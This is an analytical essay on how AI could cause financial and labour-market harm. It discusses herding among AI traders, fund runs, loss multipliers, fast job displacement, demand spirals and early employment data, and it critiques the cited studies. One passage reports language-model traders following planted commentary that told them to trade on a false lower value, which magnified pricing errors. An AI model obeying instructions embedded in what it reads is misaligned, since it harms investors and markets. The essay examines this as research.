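If a thousand traders each toss a coin to decide whether to buy or sell one share, their orders almost cancel out. The typical imbalance is about 30 shares, too few to move the price much. If all thousand sell, the price has to fall until other people are willing to buy 1,000 shares. Traders may herd in this way because they copy one another or because they reason alike from the same information. Experiments with AI traders have given quite different results for these two kinds of herding.

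### From similar trades to a crash

A sudden fall in prices does the most damage when investors have borrowed to buy. Suppose a fund has $10 million of its own money, borrows $40 million, and holds $50 million of shares. Its lenders let it hold shares worth at most five times its own money. If the shares fall by 4%, they are worth $48 million, and the fund's own money shrinks to $8 million because it still owes $40 million. It may now hold only $40 million of shares, so it has to sell $8 million worth, a sixth of what it owns.

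A single fund forced to sell its shares would easily find buyers. If hundreds of funds hold the same shares with similar loans, a fall in the price forces them all to sell at once, which pushes the price down further and forces another round of sales. Funds that need cash also sell whatever else they own, so the losses reach investors who never held the original shares. If the funds can't repay their loans, their banks lose money too.

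Something like this happened in August 2007, when several American hedge funds that chose shares by computer lost heavily within a few days, though the stock market as a whole moved little. The economists Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo later argued that one large fund had probably sold its portfolio quickly, causing losses at funds with similar portfolios and forcing them to sell too. Prices rebounded on 10 August, too late for funds that had already sold.

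In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged within minutes and recovered most of the loss the same afternoon. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, blame algorithms that followed similar rules of thumb, and put the temporary loss at nearly $1 trillion. Official investigators attributed the crash more to a single large automated sell order, to which faster traders then reacted. The crash did not involve language models or do lasting damage to the wider economy, so it is a precedent for the mechanism rather than for a catastrophe.

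### AI traders and the AI bubble

People who warn that AI could crash the stock market often mean that AI companies' shares are too expensive. In a November 2025 Federal Reserve survey, 30% of the Fed's market contacts named AI as a possible shock over the next 12 to 18 months. They mainly worried that investors' enthusiasm for AI had driven up share prices and might fade, according to WICPA's *Fed survey* (2025).

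Herding by AI traders is a separate risk from the overvaluation of AI companies. AI traders could herd into wheat or government bonds, and AI companies could be overvalued even if people made every trade themselves. In *The Opportunities and Risks AI Presents for the Economy and Financial System*, Federal Reserve governor Cook (2026) discusses correlated trading separately from the growing debt that pays for data centres, of which companies have announced more than $1.5 trillion worth. Cecchetti and colleagues likewise mention AI companies' valuations only in a footnote to their report on systemic risk. Evidence for one risk is not evidence for the other, although the two could combine if AI traders all sold AI shares at once.

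### Whether better models trade more alike

Ross and colleagues tested whether language models reason alike about trades. They gave seven models 64 market scenarios that differed in the gap between a share's price and its underlying value, the recent price trend, volatility, and analysts' views. They had each model answer every scenario five times and averaged its answers.

They then split each model's trades into two parts. The first is the response to the gap between a share's value and its price. If a share is worth $120 and costs $100, the $20 gap is a good reason to buy, and trades that respond to it push the price towards the right level. The second part is whatever the gap doesn't explain. As with shared errors, adding traders can't remove the correlated part of these leftovers. In this experiment, the variance of the average leftover could not fall below 0.010, about half the 0.021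 for a single model.

Across the 21 pairs of the seven models, the leftovers were more strongly correlated in pairs with higher average capability. This held whether Ross and colleagues measured capability by a test of knowledge and reasoning or by people's votes on which model answers better. Capability and shared provider together explained 58% of the variation between pairs when capability was measured by the test, and 47% when it was measured by votes. Coming from the same company made no significant difference. If this is right, buying models from several suppliers would do little to stop AI traders from acting alike.

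The 21 pairs are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because they come from only seven models. Each model appears in six pairs, so one unusual model can shift six data points, and an ordinary significance test that treats the pairs as independent will overstate the significance of the results. So small a sample could also miss a real effect of sharing a provider. Kim and colleagues did find such an effect on exam questions, with far more models. The most capable model in this experiment was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was much less capable than the best models available by September 2026.

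Better models may also agree more for a less worrying reason. As Ross and colleagues acknowledge, the leftovers are not all mistakes. The calculation removes only the response to the price gap, so two good models that both take sensible account of analysts' views would have correlated leftovers. Weaker models may answer more erratically, which lowers their correlation with other models. In that case, better models agree more partly because they are better, and whether their agreement is dangerous depends on what they agree about.

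### When the shared information is wrong

Ross and colleagues studied this question in a simulated market for one share. The share's underlying value starts at $100, jumps to $120 after a third of the 100 rounds, and drops to $90 after two thirds. Some traders are language models, and the rest are "noise traders" who buy and sell at random. After each round, the price moves in proportion to the difference between buying and selling. The researchers ran separate markets for three models and repeated each set-up five times.

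When the language models had accurate information, greater adoption made prices more accurate, even though the models were all copies of the same one. The average gap between price and value fell steadily as the models replaced noise traders, and it was smallest when no noise traders were left.

In the next experiment, every model also read eight pieces of market commentary each round. In one version the commentary was mixed, ordinary remarks, and the models still traded well. In the other, all eight pieces claimed that the displayed value was 25–30% too high. The pricing error now rose with the share of AI traders. When all the traders were language models, the error was five to seven times as large as in a market with only noise traders.

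Suppose the share is worth $120 but trades at $100. A trader that believes the commentary will value the share at only about $92 to $96, and will sell instead of buying. The other traders will correct the mistake if only one in a hundred makes it, but if they all make it, nobody is left to push the price back up.

| Model | Shares ordered per $1 of mispricing, accurate information | Average pricing error, accurate information | Orders in the right direction, misleading commentary |
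|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 | 1.51 | $1.33 | 68% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.25 | $1.69 | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.15 | $2.10 | 42% |

The table shows markets in which only the named model traded. The most capable model, Sonnet, did worst in both experiments. In the experiment with accurate information, this was because its smaller orders corrected the price more slowly. Three models are too few to show that capability was the cause, and the experiment with misleading commentary had only three runs for each set-up.

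A bigger problem is that the commentary told the models to trade on the lower value, so the experiment can't separate herding from instruction-following. A model that follows instructions in its input would make the same mistake even if it were the only AI trader. The experiment also had no human comparison group, and the noise traders couldn't be misled because they didn't read anything. A better test would give the models false news without an instruction, let some of them read something else, and include human professionals.

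The result is still relevant to adoption because the same misleading commentary did more damage as the models' share of the market rose, even though the models themselves didn't change. Real markets also react to shared false information. In *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (which has the same title as Cecchetti and colleagues' report), Meng and Chen (2026) mention a typographical error that sent shares in the ride-hailing company Lyft up 67% in after-hours trading. They offer this as an example of algorithms responding alike, though it doesn't show that AI systems did the buying.

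Together, the two market experiments suggest that harm could fall before it rises, as with the hospitals' shared diagnostic model. Prices might become more accurate each year as AI traders multiply, until the traders all trade on the same false story.

### Whether language models copy one another

In the traditional economic theory of herding, each trader has some private information but can also see what others have done. If the first few traders buy, the next may reasonably conclude that they know something, ignore her own doubts and buy too. Later traders see one more purchase, although it added no new information. Economists call this an information cascade.

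In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, a Federal Reserve working paper, Hansen and Lee (2025) tested whether language models herd. They repeated an experiment that other economists had run with 32 financial professionals, with four models in their place. The traders deal in an asset that turns out to be worth either 0 or 100 and starts at a price of 50. Each trader sees the earlier trades and gets a private signal that is right 70% of the time, then states what they would do if the signal were good and if it were bad. A trader who would buy in both cases after others have bought is herding.

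The language models followed their own signals in 61–97% of decisions, depending on the version of the experiment, compared with 46–51% for the professionals. The models traded regardless of their signal in 0–9% of decisions, and when they did, they went against the crowd.

The models acted independently partly because they failed to reason about what earlier trades implied. In one version of the experiment, the rules made it profitable to follow the crowd in more than a third of the models' decisions, but the models never did. In an example from results Hansen and Lee presented in June 2026, four of the previous six traders had bought and the price had reached 62. Claude 3.7 valued the asset at 70 with a good signal and 30 with a bad one, as if nobody had traded before. Someone who took the earlier trades into account would have valued it at 96 or 83, both above the price, and would have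 bought with either signal.

When Hansen and Lee added guidance on how to make the most profitable decision, the models herded in 47% of decisions. This matters because a bank would surely tune its trading system for profit. Herding for good reasons can help prices reflect what people know, but Hansen and Lee note it can also speed up price movements and concentrate sales at one moment. The models' good behaviour also weakened when the researchers used red for good news and green for bad, with the share of decisions that followed the signal falling from 99% to 51%.

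The experiment also leaves out the danger that Ross and colleagues studied. Hansen and Lee gave each trader a separate signal, so traders who relied on their own information often acted differently. If real AI traders form their private views by running similar models on the same news, they may all sell together even if each ignores the crowd. Hansen and Lee say that their definition of herding is narrower than the one in most warnings about AI, and they leave the effect of shared models for others to study.

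Their human and AI results both came from calm laboratory conditions. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) notes that no experiment has yet tested whether AI agents follow the crowd more when markets are under stress, which is when herding would do most harm. Behaviour may also differ considerably between models and settings. *Machine Spirits* (2026), a study of language models trading in simulated asset markets, concludes that it is hard to know whether such a market will produce a bubble.

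### Runs on an investment fund

A run is a form of herding in which investors withdraw their money because they expect others to do so. Investors in a mutual fund can usually withdraw their money at short notice. If many do so, the fund may have to sell its assets cheaply, and those who stay bear the loss. It can therefore make sense to leave a healthy fund if you think everyone else is about to leave.

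In *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, a European Central Bank research bulletin, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) simulated this situation with two kinds of AI investor. One was a language model, and the other used Q-learning, a method in which a program tries different actions, keeps a running estimate of the reward from each, and increasingly chooses the one with the highest estimate.

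The Q-learning investors all withdrew their money, even when the fund could have survived everyone leaving. Anand and colleagues explain this by the "hot stove effect". To use invented numbers, suppose withdrawing always pays $1, while staying pays $1.50 nine times in ten and nothing the tenth time. Staying is better on average, at $1.35, but an investor that stays twice and gets nothing once has averaged only 75 cents, so it switches to withdrawing. Like the recruitment platform that gave up on good candidates, it then never gathers the evidence that would correct its mistake. The programs reach the same bad habit separately because they learn in the same way, without needing to copy one another or share a false story.

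The language models never withdrew from a strong fund. They were unpredictable in the middle range, where the fund would survive if most investors stayed and fail if most left. Economic theory allows for two outcomes there, because each investor does best by matching the others. The models' written reasoning showed that identical models with identical instructions made different predictions about what the others would do. When each model received its own slightly inaccurate information about the fund, their predictions became more alike and they tended to take the same action. The Q-learning investors didn't respond to this information.

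This result is compatible with the finding by Ross and colleagues that language models trade alike, because the inputs differed. Ross and colleagues gave their models either a fair value to aim at or unanimous commentary in favour of aiming lower, so the input always pointed to one answer. In the middle range of the fund experiment, the input favoured neither answer, so small random differences in the models' reasoning determined the choice. Averaging may also have contributed to the difference between the studies. Ross and colleagues averaged five answers to each scenario when they measured correlation, which removes much of the variation that Anand and colleagues observed.

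Both results are therefore consistent with language models acting together when their information points clearly in one direction. If so, they would be fairly safe in ordinary uncertainty and more dangerous when a dramatic story dominates the news. This reading is plausible but rests on two simulations, whereas real investors, human or AI, would also watch prices and talk to one another.

The fund experiment also suggests that AI can become more dangerous without becoming more capable. Q-learning, an old and simple method that is far less capable than a language model at almost everything, produced the worse runs. Real trading systems are more complicated than the programs in the simulation, but regulators who looked only at frontier models would miss this kind of risk.

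### How losses could feed on themselves

Meng and Chen try to estimate how much AI adoption makes market losses worse. Their central quantity, the "coupling" r, is

r = (adoption × signal correlation × feedback) / price impact

Adoption is the share of institutional investors that rely on AI. Signal correlation is how similar the AI systems' errors are. Feedback is how strongly a wrong price changes the asset's real value, for example by making it harder for a company with a falling share price to borrow. Price impact is how far an order of a given size moves the price.

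If AI traders' shared pessimism causes a loss of $100, a fraction r of it comes back as a further loss. A fraction r of that loss also comes back, and so on. The total is

100 × (1 + r + r² + r³ + …) = 100 × 1/(1 − r)

Meng and Chen put r between 0.15 and 0.35. At 0.15, the multiplier is 1/0.85, or about 1.18, so a $100 loss becomes $118. At 0.35, it is 1/0.65, or about 1.54, and the loss becomes $154. The multiplier rises faster as r approaches 1, so doubling r from 0.35 to 0.7 would turn a $100 loss into $333.

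In the model, when most investors use similar AI, prices vary less on ordinary days but losses are larger on the worst days. A regulator who watched only everyday price swings would therefore underestimate the risk.

The formula's denominator is hard to justify because it makes losses larger when price impact is low. Low price impact normally means a deep market, one that can absorb large orders without much change in price, and we would expect such a market to cope better with shared errors. Meng and Chen also say that AI adoption makes the market thinner, but in their equations it lowers price impact, which by their own definition makes the market deeper. These problems affect their numerical results, but not the general idea that losses can feed on themselves.

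### The jump to a uniform market

The model also predicts that adoption could rise suddenly. A fund manager who loses money is less likely to lose her job if other managers lost money in the same way. So the more managers use AI, the riskier it is for the others to rely on their own judgement.

Suppose, as an invented example, that 30 of 100 managers use AI whatever the others do, 60 would switch to it once at least 35 managers used it, and ten would never switch. Adoption stays at 30. If employers become slightly less forgiving, so that the 60 would switch once 30 managers used AI, all of them switch and adoption jumps to 90. A small increase in career pressure has made the market nearly uniform and sharply raised the loss multiplier.

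If nothing else changed, making employers more forgiving again would reverse the jump. But Meng and Chen add that managers who rely on AI gradually lose their own skill. Because their judgement is now worse, career pressure has to fall much further before they go back to relying on it. This is hysteresis, as with the hospitals that had lost their triage nurses. In one of Meng and Chen's simulations, the market took about eight years to become uniform and more than 15 to become diverse again.

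These results follow from assumptions about career pressure and lost skill that the paper doesn't test directly. In the simulation meant to show the uniform market emerging, adoption rose from 10% to only 40.5% over about 20 simulated years. Meng and Chen also accept that managers who seem to have lost skill may have sensibly chosen to pay attention elsewhere, in which case they could recover quickly.

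### Is adoption really 70%?

To get their range for r, Meng and Chen assume that 70% of institutional investors have adopted AI. They inferred that figure from the growing similarity of the holdings that large American investment managers have to report every quarter, without asking investors whether they used AI.

Portfolios did become more alike. Their average similarity, on a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical), rose from 0.089 in 2013–2016 to 0.100 in the following six years. The average overlap between managers' ten largest holdings rose from 38% to 52%. But there are other good explanations. Index funds grew, and a few technology companies came to make up a much larger part of the stock market, so even managers who never used AI would have ended up with more of the same shares. Meng and Chen run several checks for this and describe their evidence of a causal effect as suggestive.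 Their similarity data end in 2022, just as ChatGPT appeared, so the data provide almost no evidence about language models.

The reasoning is also close to circular. If similar portfolios count as evidence that investors use AI, we can't then use them to show that AI makes portfolios similar.

The result depends a good deal on the adoption estimate. If adoption were 20% and everything else in the formula stayed the same, r would be between about 0.04 and 0.10, and AI would increase losses by 4–11% instead of 18–54%. A 10% fall in the market would become a fall of about 11% at most, which would be harmful but hardly a new kind of danger.

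### How much trading AI directs

Algorithms already do most share trading. Anand and colleagues report that algorithms based on machine learning account for 60–70% of share trading by volume in the United States and other major markets. Meng and Chen give 60–80% for algorithmic systems in general, but they cite research from 2011 and 2014, long before traders used language models. They also cite a 2025 report in which about 91% of hedge funds said they were using AI tools or planning to. That figure does not separate funds that let AI trade from funds that only plan to use it for tasks such as summarising documents.

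None of these figures measures the trading that language models direct, and Cook's description suggests such trading is still a small part of the market. She says financial firms first adopted the current AI tools for compliance, call centres and back-office work, and that the next generation should spread more widely into dealings with clients and markets. Hansen and Lee also describe adoption as early, with market-wide effects still to come.

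Language models may influence trading through advice sooner than by trading themselves, because advice doesn't require giving an AI agent permission to trade. Anand and colleagues note that private investors increasingly ask language models about money. If one in a thousand of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users (an invented proportion) asked during a crash whether to sell, 1.2 million people would be consulting the same adviser, though they might not get the same answer or follow it.

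### What the authorities have said

Financial authorities have warned about AI herding, mostly as a possibility. In their survey of earlier work, Hansen and Lee report that the Financial Stability Board warned about the danger of similar models in 2024 and that the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned about market concentration in 2025. They also note that, in a 2024 International Monetary Fund report, herding was among the risks people cited most often for generative AI in capital markets. In December 2025, Cecchetti and colleagues, writing for the European Systemic Risk Board's scientific committee, ranked the use of similar models third among the features of AI that could worsen systemic risk. They ranked speed fifth, because automated reactions are harder to stop once they start.

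Cook's speech in May 2026 was more balanced. She listed correlated trading among the risks that policymakers and academics associate with AI, along with collusion between models, market manipulation and greater market concentration. She also described Hansen and Lee's experiment and said that AI could lead to fewer bubbles. She was right to call this only a possibility, since models that don't copy other traders may still reason alike.

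The official warnings aren't based on an observed case of language models herding in a real market, and the experiments don't estimate how likely a crash is. Cecchetti and colleagues say that authorities still need better information about how much the financial sector uses AI.

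## How fast job displacement could outrun adjustment

New technology takes some tasks away from workers and creates others for them. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo call these effects displacement and reinstatement. A bank's chatbot displaces call-centre staff, for example, but the bank may then hire people to check the chatbot's answers. In the past the two effects have roughly balanced, but that may be changing. Research by David Autor and colleagues, cited in *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026), found that displacement has intensified over the past four decades and that new work has not always kept pace.

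Even if new tasks eventually make up for all the lost ones, they may come too late for the people who lost their jobs, or require skills those people lack. *Fast and Slow Technological Transitions* (Adão, Beraja and Pandalai-Nayar, 2024) examines how American men moved between occupations after two waves of innovation. After 1900, both older and younger men moved into the occupations that used new manufacturing technology, and employment there rose quickly. After 1980, wages rose quickly in occupations that relied on computers, but their share of employment grew only after 2000, and younger workers accounted for all the growth. Adão and colleagues think this is because computer-intensive work was less like the jobs older workers already had.

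If few people change occupation in mid-career, adjustment depends mostly on retirements, which can absorb slow job losses but not fast ones. Suppose AI takes over 30% of all jobs, and one in 40 of the people who hold those jobs retires each year. Retirements would then offset losses equal to 0.75% of the workforce each year. If the change took 20 years, another 0.75% of the workforce would have to find a different kind of work each year. If it took five years, 5.25% would.

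### Adoption along an S-curve

Levy Yeyati (2026), in *Too Fast to Adjust*, models this problem by fixing the share of jobs that AI will eventually take over and varying only the speed of adoption, k. If a is the fraction of that automation already completed, it grows each year by

k × a × (1 − a)

Growth is slow at first because few firms have adopted AI, and slow at the end because few jobs are left to automate. It is fastest halfway through, when a × (1 − a) peaks at one quarter. The peak rate of displacement is therefore k/4 times the share of jobs eventually automated.

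Displaced workers join a queue for retraining. Each year some find new work and others permanently stop looking. Levy Yeyati suggests that 20% to 50% of the queue might find work each year. The table uses 20% and, for simplicity, assumes that nobody stops looking.

| With 30% of jobs automated | k = 0.2 | k = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Peak displacement, share of workforce a year | 1.5% | 6% |
| Time from 10% to 90% of the automation | 22 years | 5.5 years |
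| Longest queue, share of workforce | 6.5% | 15% |

Fast displacement does lasting harm because it leads more people to leave the labor force permanently. In Levy Yeyati's model, people are more likely to give up looking for work when newly displaced workers arrive faster than others find jobs, and when pay is low. Retrained workers push pay down by competing for the jobs that remain. The model compares a slow transition (k = 0.15) with a fast one (k = 1) when AI automates 35% of jobs. Of the people who were working or looking for work at the start, 93% still are at the end of the slow transition, and 85% at the end of the fast one.

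Wages are a misleading measure of this loss. In the jobs that AI can't do, pay ends up at 80% of its original level after the slow transition and 85% after the fast one. Pay is higher after the fast one because more of the people competing for those jobs have given up. A government that looked only at wages would wrongly conclude that the faster transition was better for workers.

Older workers are probably the most likely to give up. A follow-up paper, *Too Old to Adjust* (Levy Yeyati, 2026), assumes that they complete retraining less often and finds that fast adoption then does more harm in an ageing workforce.

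Levy Yeyati describes retraining capacity as finite, but in his equations a fixed fraction of the queue of displaced workers finds work each year, so doubling the queue doubles the number of retrained workers. Real colleges have a limited number of places. If a country could retrain only 2% of its workforce a year, slow adoption (k = 0.2) would create no queue, because displacement never exceeds 1.5% a year. With fast adoption (k = 0.8), the queue would reach 13% of the workforce and then take almost eight more years to clear. A limit on places therefore makes the contrast between slow and fast adoption sharper, and Levy Yeyati's main point still holds.

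### Why firms might adopt too fast

A firm that replaces its clerks with AI saves their wages, but has no reason to consider the longer queue this creates for clerks displaced by other firms, or the cost to society when some clerks never work again. Levy Yeyati concludes that firms therefore adopt AI faster than is best for society. In his main example, the best adoption speed is k = 0.36, and the market's is k = 0.90.

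Better retraining raises the best speed of adoption. With training places for 2% of the workforce each year, the fastest adoption that creates no queue is k = 0.27, and with places for 4% it is 0.53. Levy Yeyati therefore thinks governments should build up retraining before displacement peaks, rather than simply slow AI down. Places that open afterwards come too late for people who have already given up.

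The size of the gap between the market's speed and the best speed is mostly an assumption. Levy Yeyati calls the market's speed of 0.90 illustrative, and it is well above the 0.3 to 0.6 he gets from surveys of AI adoption. The best speed of 0.36 falls within that range, so the market might already be adopting AI at about the right speed. He also proposes setting the social cost of permanent exit so that the model matches the "observed" gap between the two speeds, but nobody can observe the best speed.

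The survey range may be too high. Surveys count a firm as an adopter once it uses AI at all, but AI use can spread through an economy much faster than AI replaces workers. Nine in ten executives whom Yotzov and colleagues surveyed had seen no effect on employment.

### What faster adoption is worth

The model also assumes that faster adoption brings the benefits of AI sooner but does not make them larger. This limits the value of faster adoption, but the limit could still be high.

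At Levy Yeyati's best speed, displacement peaks after about eight years. With k = 1, it peaks after three, so society gets most of the benefits about five years sooner. If AI eventually adds 10% to output, getting that increase five years sooner is worth about half a year's national output. If it adds 1%, the gain is a twentieth of a year's output.

But his charts also show permanent exit rising from 10.7% to 14.7% of the workforce. If wages make up 56% of national income, losing those extra workers reduces annual output by roughly 2.2%. If they would otherwise have worked for another 15 years, the total loss is about a third of a year's output, not counting the harm to the workers themselves.

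By this rough estimate, fast adoption is worth its economic cost if AI adds 10% to output, but clearly isn't if AI adds 1%. Acemoglu's estimate is close to the lower figure, at 0.7–1.6% over a decade (reported in Chen 2026, *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand*). Many AI developers expect far more. The case for slowing down is therefore strongest if AI can replace people but can't make society much richer.

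Faster adoption might also increase the total benefit, for instance if firms that adopt early discover new kinds of work for people. In an extension of his model, Levy Yeyati lets new tasks appear over time, and the best speed of adoption is higher when they appear faster. He does not model the possibility that adoption itself creates these tasks, leaving that for future work.

### When laid-off workers stop spending

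Job losses can also spread through spending. People who lose their wages buy less, so other firms sell less. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas show why firms might keep automating even if they all foresee this.

In a simple example, seven firms sell to each other's workers. A task costs $100 in wages, or $30 if AI does it. Workers spend half their income on these firms' products, and people who are laid off recover 30% of their lost income. Each layoff therefore costs the seven firms a total of $35 in sales. But the firm that lays the worker off saves $70 and bears only a seventh of the lost sales, or $5.

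Some tasks are harder to automate than others, so the firms don't automate everything. With the integration costs in one of Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's illustrations, each of the seven firms automates 65% of its tasks. If each stopped at 35%, automation would raise their profits by about 6% of the original wage bill, instead of less than 2%. No firm has a reason to stop first, because the other six firms' layoffs would still reduce its sales.

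The model explains well why firms might automate too much, but it doesn't produce a depression, because each firm chooses how much to automate once and the process ends there. The basic version also assumes that owners spend none of their extra profit on the firms' products. If laid-off workers find better-paid jobs, the result reverses and firms automate too little.

### Chen's stress test

Chen adds that firms respond to falling sales by automating more, which could turn overuse into a spiral. He describes three possible outcomes. If new tasks appear at least as fast as AI removes old ones, workers keep their share of national income. If AI removes tasks faster than new ones appear, workers' share may fall and then settle at a lower level. Or each round of job cuts may reduce spending enough to cause a larger round, until workers' share collapses.

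Chen simulates these outcomes for different rates of improvement in AI, assuming no government response. At 5% a year, workers' share of income declines slowly, much as it has in the past. At 20% a year, consumption falls by 5–12% over ten years, and at 40% by 15–30%. American consumption fell by 5% in the financial crisis of 2007–2009, but that fall took only 18 months, and the 20% scenario would be easier to cope with because a fall of about 10% would be spread over a decade.

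Chen also ran the model 2,000 times with different assumptions. In the median run, new tasks absorbed the displaced workers, but about 14% of runs produced a shortfall in demand of more than 30%. That 14% depends on the range of assumptions he chose to sample, so it isn't the probability of a crisis. Chen calls the exercise a stress test, not a forecast.

### The error in the proof

Chen's proof of when the spiral becomes explosive appears to contain a sign error. In his model, the yearly change in workers' share of income is

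new tasks − direct automation − β × (shortfall in demand)

where β measures how strongly firms respond to disappointing sales by automating. To find out whether the economy is stable, we ask whether a small fall in workers' share dies out or grows. According to the printed proof, it dies out if displacement and the response to weak demand are together strong enough. That would make the spiral a source of stability, which is the opposite of what Chen says in the text.

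Working directly from Chen's equations gives a more sensible answer. Chen assumes that people spend 85% of wages and 15% of income from capital, so if workers' share falls by one percentage point, consumption falls by 0.7% of output. If firms had expected demand to stay the same, and investment and government spending don't change, then with Chen's β of 0.3 the shortfall takes a further 0.21 points off workers' share in the next year. If nothing offset it, the fall in workers' share would double in a little over three years.

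Several things could stop this spiral. As wages fall, replacing workers saves less money. Cheap labour may also encourage firms to invent new tasks for people. And firms will presumably learn to expect lower sales, which would eliminate the shortfall, since Chen defines it as the gap between expected and actual demand. The spiral is explosive only if the effect of lower spending outweighs all of these effects combined, and nobody has measured whether it does.

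A demand spiral remains possible, but Chen's claim that it starts above a certain rate of AI progress doesn't hold in the corrected version. Faster progress causes a larger initial shock, but the rate of progress doesn't by itself determine whether the fall in demand becomes self-reinforcing. Chen's printed formula is also inconsistent with his scenarios. With his own figures, the formula gives a threshold of about 44–46% a year, so even the 40% scenario, which he describes as explosive, would be stable.

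The simulated falls in consumption may still hold, since they don't rely on the proof, but they depend on β and on the assumption that people spend only 15% of capital income. Chen acknowledges that other research puts that figure at 30–40%. At 35%, the yearly feedback drops from 0.21 points to 0.15.

### What happened after imports from China grew

The best-measured case of slow adjustment is the growth of American imports from China after 1990, often called the China shock. Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues estimated that it eliminated 2.0 to 2.4 million American jobs between 1999 and 2011. Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson later compared places that faced more Chinese competition with places that faced less. The growth in imports had levelled off by 2010, but employment and income per person in the places that faced more were still depressed in 2019. For every 100 manufacturing jobs these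 places lost, total employment fell by about 86, which means that work in other industries did not replace most of the lost jobs.

Levy Yeyati cites this episode because it supports the most important assumption in his model, that many displaced workers never return to work. It is also worrying because the shock was much smaller than the ones he models. Even 2.4 million jobs over 12 years is about 0.15% of American jobs a year. Displacement peaks at ten times that rate in his slow scenario and 40 times in his fast one.

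However, the China shock hit particular towns, often ones with a single main industry, while AI may spread job losses more evenly. A town that loses its furniture factory also loses customers for its restaurants and part of its tax base. If AI displaces a few people in every town, local economies may cope better, but displaced workers would have no unaffected region to move to. Comparing places also can't show whether the country gained jobs elsewhere, for example in firms that benefited from cheaper imported parts.

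American employers lay off or dismiss roughly 20 million people in a normal year, more than a tenth of the workforce, and most of them soon find similar jobs. The danger with AI is that the workers it displaces may have no similar jobs to move to.

### When job loss becomes a catastrophe

The China shock ruined many lives but was not a national catastrophe, whereas the Great Depression was. American unemployment rose from about 3% in 1929 to about 25% in 1933, and on the usual estimates it was still close to 15% in 1940. It seems reasonable to call job loss catastrophic if at least a fifth of workers have no job for several years and nothing else replaces most of their lost income.

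Levy Yeyati's slow scenario falls well short of the threshold. Adding ordinary unemployment of 4% to the queue of 6.5% gives about the same total as the American peak of 10% in 2009. In the fast scenario, the total reaches 19%, and the queue alone stays above 10% of the workforce for about six years. That is close to the threshold, but the scenario requires AI to take over 30% of jobs, most of them within six years, with few new tasks to replace them. A demand spiral could push unemployment higher.

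The income condition matters because governments can replace lost wages. If 15% of workers lost their jobs and wages made up 56% of national income, replacing all the lost pay would cost about 8% of national income a year. Rich countries already spend more than that on pensions and other benefits. In Chen's simulations, large transfers within six months keep workers' share of income above 40% even when AI improves by 20% a year.

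Chen thinks new transfer programmes usually take one to three years to arrive. Governments can act much faster in an emergency. In April 2020 almost 15% of American workers were unemployed, yet government payments raised households' disposable income that year. But the government borrowed that money for what looked like a temporary crisis. A permanent programme would need permanent taxes, probably on profits, and a country that buys its AI from abroad might struggle to tax those profits. People without work would also need enough political influence to keep the payments coming.

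After the China shock, transfers replaced only a small part of the earnings that hard-hit places lost. Job losses that build up over years may never look urgent enough to prompt a response like the one in 2020.

Another objection is that AI makes things cheaper. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas accept that this would make people better off than their model suggests, since each dollar would buy more. By Chen's figures, if workers' share of income falls from 56% to 46% and output stays the same, consumption falls by about 13%. If AI instead raises output by 15%, total consumption doesn't fall.

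That is a strong reply to the claim that automation must make spending collapse. It is less reassuring for people who lose their jobs, because much of the extra consumption goes to others. Firms may also keep the savings as profit, and housing and care may not get much cheaper.

Cheaper goods don't reduce debts. In one of Chen's examples, a borrower earns one and a half times her debt payments and has about a 2% chance of defaulting in a given year. If she permanently loses 20% of her income, that chance rises to 18%, and if she loses 30%, it rises to 40%. Such defaults could cause a banking crisis only if a great many borrowers lost income at about the same time and couldn't renegotiate their loans. That is more likely if AI displaces people over five years than over twenty.

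## What employment data show so far

American employment data show no general loss of jobs to AI so far. They do show fewer young people working in the occupations that AI could change most, and economists disagree about the reason.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

The strongest evidence of harm comes from the payroll company ADP. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers each month. It sorts occupations into five groups by exposure, a score based on how many of an occupation's tasks a language model could greatly speed up. Software developers and customer service representatives are in the most exposed group, while stock clerks have low exposure.

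Between ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the other three. Relative to November 2022 levels, their employment was 19% lower in the exposed occupations than in the rest, and nearly half of this gap came from growth in the less exposed occupations. Older workers show no comparable gap. Total employment in the sample rose by 6%, and by 4% in the most exposed group.

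Although the gap is large for the people affected, it is small relative to total employment. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard*, which updates the study every month, workers aged 22 to 25 made up 7.4% of employment in November 2022. About 57% of them worked in the two groups most exposed to AI. If those jobs had grown by 10% instead of shrinking by 11%, total employment in the sample would be about 0.9% higher. Even if AI caused the whole gap, the loss would be about 0.25% of jobs a year, a sixth of the peak rate in Levy Yeyati's slow scenario.

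The headline figure was 13% in August 2025, 16% in Brynjolfsson and colleagues' November 2025 edition and 19% in August 2026, but the three aren't directly comparable. The first two adjust for whatever else was happening at each firm. The third is the simple comparison above, which gives 15% for July 2025. By that measure, the gap grew by about 5.6 percentage points a year up to July 2025 and by four points in the following 11 months. It widened no faster over that later period, even though AI improved a great deal.

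The change of method also affects how strongly the data suggest that AI caused the employment gap for young workers. Adjusting for events at each firm helps rule out other explanations, such as a downturn at technology companies. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers Has Widened to 19%* (2026), Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that after they improved their data processing, the adjusted estimates still pointed in the same direction but depended more on how they set up the calculation.

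Official surveys show a much smaller gap. Between 2022 and 2024, young workers in the most exposed group fell behind the least exposed by 13.2 percentage points in the ADP sample, but by only 2.2 in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, which is not distinguishable from zero. The two sources give similar results for professional, information and financial services, and differ mainly on education, health and public administration. Part of the difference may come from a change in how the Bureau weights its survey. ADP's sample also contains few very small firms, and no new ones because it follows the same firms throughout. If young people found work at such firms instead, the ADP data would show a loss that didn't occur nationally.

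### Interest rates

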